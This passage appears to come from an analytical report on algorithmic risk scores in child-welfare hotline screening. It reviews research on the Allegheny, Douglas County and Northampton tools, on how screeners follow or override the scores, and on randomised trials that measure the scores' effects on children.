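Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose a statistical remedy. They argue that a model should estimate what would happen under a particular decision, such as closing the referral, instead of mixing investigated and uninvestigated families together. Their estimate of the average risk without an investigation is the mean, over all calls, of:

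s + (1 − T) ÷ (1 − π) × (Y − s)

Here s is the model's predicted risk if nobody investigates, and π is the estimated chance that a screener would investigate such a call. T is 1 if someone investigated, and Y is 1 if the bad outcome happened. For an investigated family, the formula uses the prediction alone. For the others, it adds a correction for the prediction's error. If screeners investigate 80% of calls of a certain type, the formula multiplies the error for each uninvestigated call of that type by five. That call represents itself and four similar calls that were investigated, so nobody saw what would have happened in those four without an investigation. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either s or π is accurate.

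They tried this on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, using another referral within six months as the outcome because a removal cannot be observed without an investigation. A model that ignored the effect of past investigations underestimated the risk to families whom the agency had helped. If the county had used that model to choose which half of the calls to investigate, it would have missed nearly half of the children whom courts later removed, compared with 27% under the corrected model.

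The AFST's removal model avoids this particular mistake because it learns only from investigated families. The remedy also assumes that the database contains everything that influenced both the screeners and the outcome. Coston and colleagues consider this plausible because their data included the screeners' risk ratings, but nobody can test the assumption.

The method fails if screeners always investigate a certain kind of call, because there are no uninvestigated calls to compare. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest learning from the screeners in such cases. They train a model to predict screeners' decisions and check whether each prediction rests on the past choices of many workers or only a few. They then train the risk model to predict the workers' decision where many of them consistently agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. In Allegheny's data, this improved precision on cases that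 workers consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained to predict removals did not. The model could also learn a prejudice that all the workers share, and the researchers say that data alone cannot rule this out.

### Who leaves records

The county has more information about poor families because they use more public services. If two mothers have the same depression, and one sees a private therapist while the other goes to a county clinic, only the mother who goes to the clinic has a mental health record in the data warehouse.

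The ACLU auditors looked for pairs of people in the data who were identical on every variable except whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of public mental health or addiction services. Those with a record scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, where the default can change to an investigation. The auditors also object to variables that record whether someone has ever been in jail or on juvenile probation, because a family cannot remove that history.

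The county points out that using services does not always raise the score. In version 1, receiving public benefits lowered it for 45% of families compared with similar families who did not receive them. The effect depended on who received the service, what kind it was and how recently they had received it. This rebuts the claim that the tool simply penalises poverty, but not the objection that it has more data on poor families. Version 2 dropped the benefits records because their format had changed, but it added birth records, which show whether Medicaid or private insurance paid for the delivery.

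The auditors then removed the juvenile probation variables and retrained the model. Its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of families with a probation record whom it labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. Removing the "ever" variables had the same small effect on the AUC. The model would rank children almost equally well with or without these records, so keeping them is a policy choice. However, AUC is an average over all children, so accuracy could have fallen more for the minority of families with such records.

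### Cut-points and the highest-scoring child

Screeners see one result for the whole family, which comes from the highest-scoring child. The ACLU audit gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but under the county's rule the family is high-risk because the 15-year-old scores 18.

This rule flags more families than you would expect from the 20-point scale. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children in the reference data, but 24% of referrals in the test data met the high-risk criteria. Large families are more likely to include a high scorer, although siblings' scores are usually similar. In the auditors' analysis, the county's rule would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, compared with 20% of others. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher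 than other households of the same size.

A reasonable argument for the county's approach is that its staff had to assess every child on a referral before the tool existed, and that a teenager in danger matters even if the call was about a younger sibling. But the developers mostly reported accuracy for individual children, while screeners make decisions about households. When the auditors measured accuracy by household, it was sometimes worse and the racial gaps were wider. The county could have shown every child's score, as the Colorado tool does, though that tool makes the highest score most prominent.

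### Whether case notes would do better

Some researchers doubt that choosing variables and cut-points more carefully can fix models built from coded data, and have tested caseworkers' notes as model inputs. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, studied 277 families at a Midwestern agency that helps parents get their children back. They trained models to predict whether each family would be reunited. Some models used two standard risk assessments, one in which parents rate their own attitudes and one in which caseworkers rate how the family functions. Others used 19 topics extracted by computer from the case notes.

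The best model built on the assessments was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified only 16.7% of the families who were not reunited. Most families were reunited, so a model can be accurate overall by nearly always predicting reunification. The model built on case notes identified 35.7% of the families who were not reunited, fewer than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The researchers concluded that agencies should stop trying to predict outcomes and use the notes to understand how cases unfold.

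The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The model based on assessments had complete data for only 145 families. A figure of 16.7% would result if the test included six families who were not reunited and the model identified one of them. The two models also covered different sets of families. The study used questionnaires from the start and end of a family's time with the agency, after the state had confirmed maltreatment, whereas the AFST uses linked government records when a call comes in.

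Notes have a weakness similar to that of removals as a target, because they contain what a caseworker chose to write down. But the details of a call can matter more than anything in the file, and the Colorado model does not use the current allegation. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child could score 20 because of a long family history even if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them.

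## How call screeners follow or override the score

At the Allegheny hotline, the call screener is the first person responsible for noticing and acting when a high score comes from a long family history but the new call describes nothing alarming. The screener talks to the caller, looks through the family's records, enters the details and then runs the AFST. Each call takes 25 to 35 minutes of work on average. A supervisor then reads the report, the screener's recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

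### What appears on the screen

The screener does not always see a number. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe three possible displays:

| Display | When it appears | What the county expects | What it takes to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk notice, no number | A score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | Investigation, by default | A supervisor's explicit approval |
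| A number from 1 to 20 | All other scored referrals | Nothing in particular | Does not apply |
| Low-risk notice, no number | Low scores and no young children | Screening out | No approval needed |

The county introduced its low-risk notice in November 2018. For the first 11 months, the notice appeared if the highest score was below 10 and every child was over 11, and only about 4% of referrals qualified. Since October 2019, it has covered scores up to 12, as long as no child is six or younger.

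A screener can follow a high-risk notice without any extra step, but has to convince a supervisor that an investigation would be pointless to override it. To override a low-risk notice, the screener can simply recommend an investigation. The county has therefore made it harder to override the tool when a mistake could leave a child in danger than when it could put a family through a needless investigation.

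When a score falls between the ranges that trigger the two notices, as a 14 does, the screener can recommend screening the call in or out without overriding the tool. Oversight in this range means weighing the score against the call and the file, but the county has no record of how much weight the screener gave the score.

Version 1 of the tool showed screeners a number, plus a "mandatory screen-in" label if a child's removal score was 18 or more. The number could come from either the removal score or the re-referral score, so a referral could show a 19 without the label. Between December 2016 and July 2018, the label appeared on 1,494 of 14,475 referrals. Staff screened in 63% of the labeled referrals, so in practice the "mandatory" label was a default they could override.

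The default to screen in high-scoring referrals seems to have changed decisions more than any other part of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Rittenhouse and her co-authors gave referrals from 2013 to 2019 a comparable score and compared screening decisions before and after the tool's launch in August 2016. Screen-in rates rose mainly for scores of 18 to 20, where racial gaps in screening also narrowed most. The default began at the same time as the score, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. Two of the co-authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the AFST.

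### A fault that displayed wrong scores

A software fault let researchers see what screeners do when a score is wrong. Until February 2019, some of the tool's live database queries returned zero instead of the real figure. The tool might have counted none of a mother's six earlier referrals, and a family that should have scored 16 might have scored 9. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and most of the wrong ones were too low.

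De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 referrals. Their main comparisons are these:

| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, before the launch | 58% |
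| Correct removal score of 18 or more, after the launch | 71% |
| All referrals with the mandatory label on screen | 66% |
| Referrals with the label on screen by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Screeners followed the tool only in part. After the launch, they still screened in about 45% of referrals, probably because the county had no more investigators than before, but they chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. When the displayed scores were wrong, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a high-risk family as when the label appeared.

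Screeners could compensate because the fault affected the score and not the records behind it. They still heard the caller, and the county's data system still listed the six referrals. Many had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that the tool's lack of explanation may even have helped. If the screen had listed "previous referrals: 0", a screener might have spotted the fault, or might have believed the zero and never opened the file.

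The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, the agency offered services to more than half of the families it investigated, compared with 15% of other families with the same displayed scores. Investigators do not see the score, but they can read the same history as the screener, so the service offers are not fully independent confirmation of the screener's decision.

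It is less clear that anyone recognised a wrong score. A screener who decides from the file that six referrals justify a visit, and only then glances at a score of 9, has corrected the error without noticing it. Staff who ignored the score would produce the same pattern. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that many did pay attention to it, so some screeners probably distrusted particular scores while others had decided before looking at them.

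Screeners were also worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, well above the average for all referrals. Some of these families may have had a correct score of 17 and still warranted investigation. But outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and her co-authors found little sign that screeners corrected overestimates.

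The fault also provided evidence about only one type of error, a score calculated from incorrect inputs. The researchers compared each displayed score with the score the model would have produced from correct inputs, not with whether the child was in danger. If the county's records exaggerate the danger in families that rely on public services, the corrected score will too, and a screener who checks it against those records will find no discrepancy.

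### Whether experience helps

Most of the staff in that period had learned the job before the tool arrived, which leaves open whether people trained with a score can still judge referrals independently of it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, with 16 juniors who started after it and 49 temporary staff. The three groups handled 28,736 referrals between December 2016 and December 2019.

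Senior screeners recommended investigation more often than juniors at every score. Among similar referrals with a score of 13, juniors were about 6 percentage points less likely to recommend it. Juniors also followed the score slightly more closely. The share of referrals they recommended for investigation rose by 1.1 percentage points with each additional point of the score, compared with 0.8 for seniors.

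The juniors' decisions matched the score more closely, but this did not make them worse at dealing with the fault. All three groups were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, by about 14 or 15 percentage points among referrals without the mandatory label, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. This is reassuring about new staff, but the juniors could learn from colleagues around them who had worked without the tool. A call centre with no such colleagues might do worse.

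For referrals without the label, staff treated inflated scores much like correct ones. Cheng and Chouldechova call such errors "sticky" and suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, or that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly. Under either explanation, a family with an inflated score would be more likely to face an unnecessary investigation.

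Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated calls to experienced staff, which could explain why seniors investigated more than juniors. The three groups' referrals had nearly the same average scores, but a score omits much of what makes a call complicated. The researchers also could not tell who made better decisions, because they had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated.

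### What screeners learn from the call

Statistics on thousands of referrals cannot show why a screener disagreed with a particular score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours at the Allegheny call centre, where they watched staff and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They observed screeners taking 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors making 14 decisions.

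Workers explained their overrides by citing facts that the database lacked or that the model could not interpret. In one case, a father's record seemed to have pushed the score up, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The model had no data on the visit, and staff screened the referral in.

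Screeners also asked why a family had so many referrals. A screener may learn little about the mother from ten calls by a father in a custody dispute, although he may be telling the truth. Kawakami and colleagues did not track what later happened to the families, so their account shows that workers had sensible reasons for overrides but cannot establish whether the overrides were right.

The county publishes documents on how the model works but tells its own screeners little about it, because the model's designers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Most of the workers had received only basic instruction on how to run the tool, some of it years earlier. One screener asked the interviewer which data the tool used.

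Staff tried to work out how the model scored families by betting informally on scores, discussing surprising results with colleagues, and developing theories about what the model weighed most heavily. One wanted to be able to remove a factor from the calculation to see how the score changed. This guesswork can teach people to predict a score, but not whether the score is a good guide to a child's safety. Keeping the model's details secret may prevent some manipulation, but it also makes it harder for a screener to tell whether a fact from the call is already part of the score or is new information that should change the decision.

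Workers also knew that the model predicts outcomes over the next two years, while a screener has to decide whether the call describes something that needs a visit now. Closing a referral despite a high score therefore does not always mean that the score was wrong.

Organisational pressures and incentives also affected how much staff relied on the score, whatever they thought of its accuracy. This makes agreement with the tool hard to interpret. For example, supervisors who worry about how often their office overrides the score may allow an investigation they consider unnecessary.

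### A score that comes after the discussion

Douglas County, Colorado, gives its staff a similar score without a default. A team of caseworkers reviews and discusses each referral and reaches a view before looking up the score and taking it into account. During a trial of the tool, the county let researchers record these meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 referrals, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams with access to the score.

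The teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral, including less than three minutes on the initial deliberation. If the score then matched their decision, they noted this and moved on. No one in the transcripts questioned a matching score.

Mid-range scores frustrated the caseworkers. One called 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described mid-range scores as useless. After a hard discussion, one team responded to a score of 8 with a shrug. But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, compared with 35% for those with a score of 20. Although the screen displayed these percentages, the caseworkers seem to have read 8 out of 20 as "somewhere in the middle" rather than as a sign that removal was unlikely.

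Very high and very low scores got more attention, but when they conflicted with the team's view, the caseworkers usually explained the conflict away by saying that the model gave too much weight to old history or alcohol, or didn't account for the details of the report. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

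Some of these explanations were sound, since the Douglas County model does not use the current allegation. Others were mistaken, as when several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not include criminal records. The model left out the current allegation in every case, but caseworkers raised the omission only when the score disagreed with the team. Because they raised it only then, the objection could not help them discover when their own judgment was wrong.

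The researchers found two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both towards more scrutiny. In one, a team had planned to close an allegation of physical abuse for lack of information, but after seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that the child's cuts were too ambiguous to dismiss. In the other, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

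Scores and decisions had no detectable relationship in the sample, though with so few referrals, a modest one could have gone undetected. This does not show that the teams chose badly, since they were judging a report that the model had not used. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, caseworkers knew that researchers would watch them, and the county has since changed both the model and its meetings. Still, the transcripts show how quickly a team that has already made up its mind can dismiss a contrary score, which interviews cannot show.

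### A score in the morning and none in the afternoon

Another county's experience suggests that a score without a default can also lose influence. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a model in December 2021. Screening teams there have an hour for up to four referrals. A technical limitation let teams see the score in morning sessions but not afternoon ones, which created a rough natural experiment. The data cover about 130,000 records, each for one child on one referral, from October 2020 to September 2023.

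Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score made teams less likely to screen in low-risk referrals and more likely to send those they accepted to a less intrusive type of assessment. It did not make them more likely to investigate high-risk families. The effects were modest and shrank over time, although staff consulted the score more and more. Teams may have already learned what they could from the score, or looking it up may have become a routine step that no longer influenced their decisions. The researchers also suggest that the model may have become less accurate.

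These results call for caution. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although their referrals had the same average risk score. Records from before the launch do not reliably distinguish morning from afternoon, so nobody can check whether morning teams had always screened in a larger share. The paper is also inconsistent about low-risk referrals, since one passage attributes the overall effect to higher screen-in rates among them.

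The display also influenced decisions. Each score appeared with a colour, from green to red, and the county deliberately did not tell staff how to respond to each colour. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below and just above each colour boundary, where families have almost the same predicted risk. Crossing from orange to red raised both screen-ins and formal investigations. Most other boundaries made no difference, and crossing from very low to low risk unexpectedly reduced screen-ins, so chance may explain part of the pattern. But if the red result holds, some teams treated the colour as an instruction, although the county had not given one.

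The researchers suggest a stronger default, under which teams would investigate every high-risk or very high-risk referral unless they recorded a reason not to. They argue that the model predicts removals better than the teams' decisions do, and that staff eventually disregard a tool they are free to ignore. But this model, too, leaves out the current allegation, which the law requires the team to assess. A default would probably make staff follow the score more often, as Allegheny's seems to have done, including when the score is misleading. Requiring reasons would help only if someone checked them, since the Douglas County teams rarely lacked one.

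### What an override rate leaves out

Agencies can easily count how often staff override a recommendation, but the override rate alone doesn't show how well staff oversee the tool. The rate may be low because the tool is good or because nobody is checking it, and it may be high because staff are alert or because they have stopped considering the tool's recommendations.

In a hypothetical example, three offices each receive high-risk notices for 100 referrals, 60 of which need an investigation.

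| Office | Overrides | Needless investigations avoided | Needed investigations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff check the score against the call and file | 30 | 26 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
| B: overrides have nothing to do with need | 30 | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 |
| C: staff almost always accept the notice | 5 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 60 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B misses more than four times as many children who need a visit. Office C misses the fewest, at the price of 36 needless investigations. A more informative measure would be:

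selectivity = share of wrong recommendations overridden − share of right recommendations overridden

Selectivity is 58 percentage points at office A, about 8 at office C and zero at office B. During the Allegheny fault, staff overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that appeared by mistake and 34% of all mandatory labels. The second figure includes the mistaken labels, so staff must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones, which puts their selectivity at more than 9 points. That is better than chance but far below office A.

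The calculation is possible only because the researchers could work out which labels were wrong. In ordinary use, a county seldom learns what happened to a family after an override, as with any referral it closes, so overrides are harder to evaluate than decisions to follow the tool. This may make overrides look riskier than they are.

The override rate covers only referrals that come with a recommendation. When staff in Allegheny investigated families whose scores were wrongly in the middle of the scale, they were correcting the tool's errors, as oversight is meant to do, but none of those decisions counted as overrides. The rate also leaves out screeners who think a notice is wrong but go along with it because they don't want to argue with a supervisor.

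Screeners get little help in learning which of their overrides were right. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they do not normally find out what happened to the families they screened in or out. The rare exception is after a death or near-death, when they may hear that they should have sent on a referral they closed. They get no such feedback when they send an investigator to a family unnecessarily.

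## What happened to children when workers were given a score

With so little feedback, screeners cannot tell from their own experience whether the score helps. Researchers can learn more by comparing children whose referrals staff judged with a score to children whose referrals staff judged without one. The comparison is most trustworthy when chance decides which families get a score, because the two groups should then be alike in everything else. Researchers have run such trials in Northampton County, Pennsylvania; Douglas County, Colorado; and a large Colorado county that they do not name. Elsewhere they have had to compare periods before and after a tool's launch, or places with and without a tool.

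### A trial in one Colorado county

The trial by Grimon and Mills ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. When a family was first reported, a computer randomly assigned it to have a score or not, and the family stayed in that group if it was reported again. Teams of mostly four to six workers heard the caller's account read aloud, could look up the score if the family had one, and talked until they agreed on a decision. For the other families, the same screen showed no score. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and teams wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

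Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from the whole state. This avoids judging the tool by the agency's own decisions, which is the main objection to using removals. They counted six things for each child:

- emergency, urgent or trauma admissions
- admissions for injury
- emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented, such as some for asthma
- visits related to drugs or alcohol
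- visits for assault or self-harm
- diagnoses of maltreatment

They combined these into a "harm index". For each count, they calculated how far the child was from the average of the group without scores:

z = (child's count − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The index is the average of the six z values, rescaled so that the group without scores has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Counting starts 30 days after the referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for a long-neglected problem, and that visit is a benefit. All six counts have equal weight, but doctors very seldom record a diagnosis of maltreatment, so one such diagnosis raises a child's index much more than one emergency visit does.

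| Outcome | Without a score | Change with a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | About 16 | −3.4 (a fall of 21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | About 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |
| Any hospital visit | 41.2% | −0.5 points | About 0.8 |
| Any later referral | 61.2% | −1.8 points | About 0.4 |
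| Any removal | 3.5% | +0.3 points | About 0.7 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, which the harm index just meets and the fall in injuries just misses. Plausible values for the fall in injuries range widely, from about 2% to about 40%. Teams investigated about 30% of the children in each group.

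The trial detected no effect on removals, but it could easily have missed one. The data are compatible with anything from a 1.2 percentage point drop in the removal rate to a 1.7 point rise. Since only 3.5% of children without scores were removed, a 1.7 point rise would be an increase of nearly half.

### How firm the result is

Children whom the agency removed during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than children who stayed at home. The fall of 0.05 standard deviations is about a ninth of that gap.

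Much of the overall effect comes from very few children. The worst 1% of the 4,681 children is 47 children, who range from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average on the index. Even if they had all been at 2.6, the drop in their number among families with scores would account for nearly half of the overall effect. One would hope for this from a tool meant to find children in serious danger, but the result could have changed noticeably if a handful of hospital visits had been different. Grimon and Mills also had not planned the comparison of the worst 1% in advance.

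They had registered the hospital outcomes before the analysis, but not how they would combine them. To address the concern that they chose a favorable formula, they also report results from several other formulas. Most give p-values close to 0.05, although counting each relevant hospital visit only once gives 0.10.

An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall in injury admissions, based on 3,431 children. The newer estimate, 21%, covers the whole sample, including children referred near the end of the trial, whose hospital records continue for only about two months after counting starts. Few children in either group could have been injured in so little time, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Among children referred in the first year, the harm index fell by 0.062, compared with 0.05 in the full sample. Grimon and Mills now lead with the full sample because they had not registered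 the first-year restriction in advance. The 21% figure is therefore more defensible, though it may understate the effect.

The randomisation also went wrong twice. Between November 2020 and March 2021, the team running the software accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers left out 238 children. The repair then caused a second error for children with no mother on file. The software assigned these siblings one by one, and put the whole family in the group with scores if any of them landed there, so three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of ending up without a score instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings, but could not fully repair the records of 80 children who had switched groups. If none of those children had had a relevant hospital visit, the effect on the index would shrink to 0.041, with a p-value of 0.10.

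Families might also have avoided hospitals for fear of another report, which would look like a fall in harm. There is little sign of this in the records, because the share of children with any hospital visit hardly changed, and less urgent visits hardly changed either. Overall, a real reduction in harm is more likely than not, but a single trial with results this close to the threshold needs repeating.

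### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

If the number of investigations did not change, the benefit must have come from choosing different families. Suppose a team has 100 referrals and can investigate 30. Ten of the children will be injured if nobody steps in, and investigations prevent half of the injuries among the children they reach. If the 30 families include 4 of the 10 children, the investigations prevent 2 injuries and 8 children are hurt. If the team chooses better and the 30 families include 6 of the 10, the investigations prevent 3 injuries and 7 children are hurt.

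Two results fit this account. Among families the teams turned away, the harm index was later 0.06 lower for children whose teams had scores than for children whose teams did not. Nobody had visited either group, so the teams with scores were probably better at recognising which families could safely be left alone. When investigators visited families that teams had chosen with a score, they found injuries on about 11% of the children, compared with 6% in families chosen without one.

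Teams investigated nearly the same share of families at each score with the tool as without it, so the obvious explanation, that they investigated more high scorers, is wrong. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high scorers. That result disappeared when they dropped 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that never consulted the tool.

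The researchers think that because the score already summed up the family's history, teams could spend less effort reconstructing it and more on what was new in the call. The teams' notes changed slightly in that direction. Teams with a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in difficult referrals. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations where the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and did not fall elsewhere.

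Their mathematical model makes the idea more exact. A worker has an impression of how much danger a child is in, but the impression contains error, so a sensible worker pulls it towards the average:

estimate = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

γ = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of the error)

Suppose the average risk is 10 and the team's impression from the call is 18. If the error in that impression has three times the variance of the true risk, the weight on the impression, γ, is 0.25 and the estimate is 12. If the score helps the team reduce the error variance to that of the true risk, γ rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 14. A child in real danger is then more likely to get a visit, even if the score itself was unremarkable.

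The trial cannot confirm this plausible explanation, because nobody observed the workers' estimates, and small changes in vocabulary do not by themselves explain fewer injuries. It is also odd that showing workers a score that predicts harm had no visible effect on who was investigated at each score. Grimon and Mills point out that many children with high scores already had open cases, and that the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year, so another visit might add little. They also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history. In about 300 cases, the team tried to look up a score and the system failed to show one. Those children did no better than children in the group without scores, which suggests that the number itself mattered, but there were too few of them to be sure.

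### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the agency decided by score alone, because state law requires it to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group. They ranked the children without scores by the score the model would have given them, and treated the top 30% as if the agency had investigated them.

The table shows the problem this creates. Since the teams' choices were almost unrelated to the score, the two lists would overlap only about as much as chance would predict. For 1,000 children, that gives roughly these numbers:

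| | Score would investigate | Score would close |
|---|---|---|
| Teams investigated | 90 (outcome known) | 210 (outcome without a visit unknown) |
| Teams closed | 210 (outcome with a visit unknown) | 490 (outcome known) |

For the 210 children whom only the teams would investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed that closing the case would have done no harm. This assumption favours the score, since some of those visits surely protected a child. For the 210 who would be investigated only under the score, they tried a range of values for how much a visit reduces harm.

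In the simulation, teams with a score did slightly better than the score alone as long as the benefit of a visit was no more than one standard deviation, which is already about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. The difference was well within the margin of error. The simulation therefore gives no reason to hand the decision to the model, but it does not prove that teams with a score do better than the model alone. A second simulation assumed perfect foresight, with the agency investigating the children who later come to the most harm. Even that beat the teams only if each visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, so better predictions cannot help much if visits do little good.

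A second exercise is relevant to defaults such as Allegheny County's. Among children who scored 20 but whose cases the teams closed, those in the group without scores were later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average on the harm index, compared with 0.1 in the group with scores. Teams that saw a score of 20 and still closed the case had mostly chosen children who turned out to be fairly safe. Forcing them to investigate would have caused more visits for little benefit. However, the difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.07 and is based on few children. A default might also do more good in a county whose staff overrode high scores carelessly.

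### Northampton County: staff acted on high scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of similar size with a different result. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a score with the usual case records. With the score, the agency removed more of the children at the highest predicted risk from their homes and gave that group more services. Little changed for children with lower scores. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment.

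In Northampton's trial, staff seem to have used the score as its designers would expect, by giving more attention to the children at highest risk. In the Colorado county, the score appears to have helped teams think about things it did not measure. These findings are compatible because the two agencies gave the score to different people at different moments. A supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case can use a ranking of long-term risk directly, but a team deciding whether this week's call justifies a visit needs to know what happened this week, which the Colorado model leaves out.

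The two trials also measured improvement differently, and later referrals are a weaker measure than hospital visits. Suppose an agency removes 20 of the 100 highest-scoring children when workers don't see the scores, and 30 when they do. If half of the children who stay at home are referred again and none of those in foster care are, later referrals fall from 40 to 35, although no home has become safer. The removed children may well be safer, and the added services may have helped families who stayed together. But a drop in referrals cannot show how much of the improvement came from helping families and how much from separating them.

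More removals at high scores also affect how the county should judge the model. When Northampton signed an agreement for the tool, it was meant to predict a child's long-term likelihood of "future involvement by child welfare", according to The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool*. A supervisor who responds to a high score with services or a removal makes that prediction come true. The model will then look more accurate in the records, and a new version trained on them may learn to predict involvement that the old version's scores led to.

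### Douglas County: a trial with a blunter design

Douglas County ran a trial in which it assigned team meetings, rather than families, to have scores or not. The results were modest. Eiermann and colleagues, who recorded some of the meetings, report that the main analysis by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found that teams with scores treated low-scoring referrals much as before and were slightly more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. They think this suggests that caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than they fear making an unnecessary visit.

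Assigning meetings makes a real effect harder to find, for two reasons. Referrals discussed by the same people on the same morning resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of separately assigned families. The usual formula for the effective sample size is:

effective number = number of referrals ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of referrals per meeting and ρ measures how similar decisions within a meeting are. With five referrals per meeting, as in the recordings, and an invented ρ of 0.1, 1,000 referrals provide only as much information as about 714 independent ones.

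The larger problem, as Grimon and Mills point out, is that a family reported again to the Douglas County hotline could move from a meeting with scores to one without, or the reverse. If half of the meetings had scores, a family reported three times had a 7-in-8 chance that some team would see its score. The two groups of families gradually became alike, so the trial gives some evidence about decisions on a given morning but little about what later happened to a child.

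The timing of the score may also explain part of the weak effect. Douglas County's teams looked it up only after reaching a view, while the teams in the trial with hospital data saw it before they deliberated. Nobody has compared the two orders within the same agency. Doing so would be useful and easy, since it needs no change to the model.

### Before and after the launch in Allegheny County

The best-known tool has no randomised trial. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated it twice for Allegheny County, using data from before and after the launch. Their main method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a line to the months before a change and asks whether the later months depart from it:

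Yₜ = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (months since launch)

Y is the outcome in month t, and D is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The term b captures the trend that already existed, c any sudden jump and d any change in slope. Without b, the estimate of the tool's effect would include any improvement that was already under way. For example, if the share of investigated families who needed help had been rising by half a percentage point a month, it would be six points higher a year later even without the tool.

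The method cannot separate the tool's effects from those of anything else that changed in the same month. In Allegheny, the default to investigate high scorers arrived with the tool, so the evaluators could only judge the two together. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* adds that the county had used no structured risk assessment before the AFST. The evaluation therefore compares the tool with unaided judgement, and does not show whether a model does better than the checklists that many other hotlines use.

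The first evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found mixed results. Staff became better at identifying children who needed further help, but one measure of accuracy may have fallen slightly. The evaluators also found no evidence that screeners had become more consistent. This is disappointing for a tool that gives all screeners the same score, but they still decide individually how much weight to give it. The finding also fits the persistent gap between senior and junior screeners at the hotline. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the methods as strong but less robust than a randomised trial.

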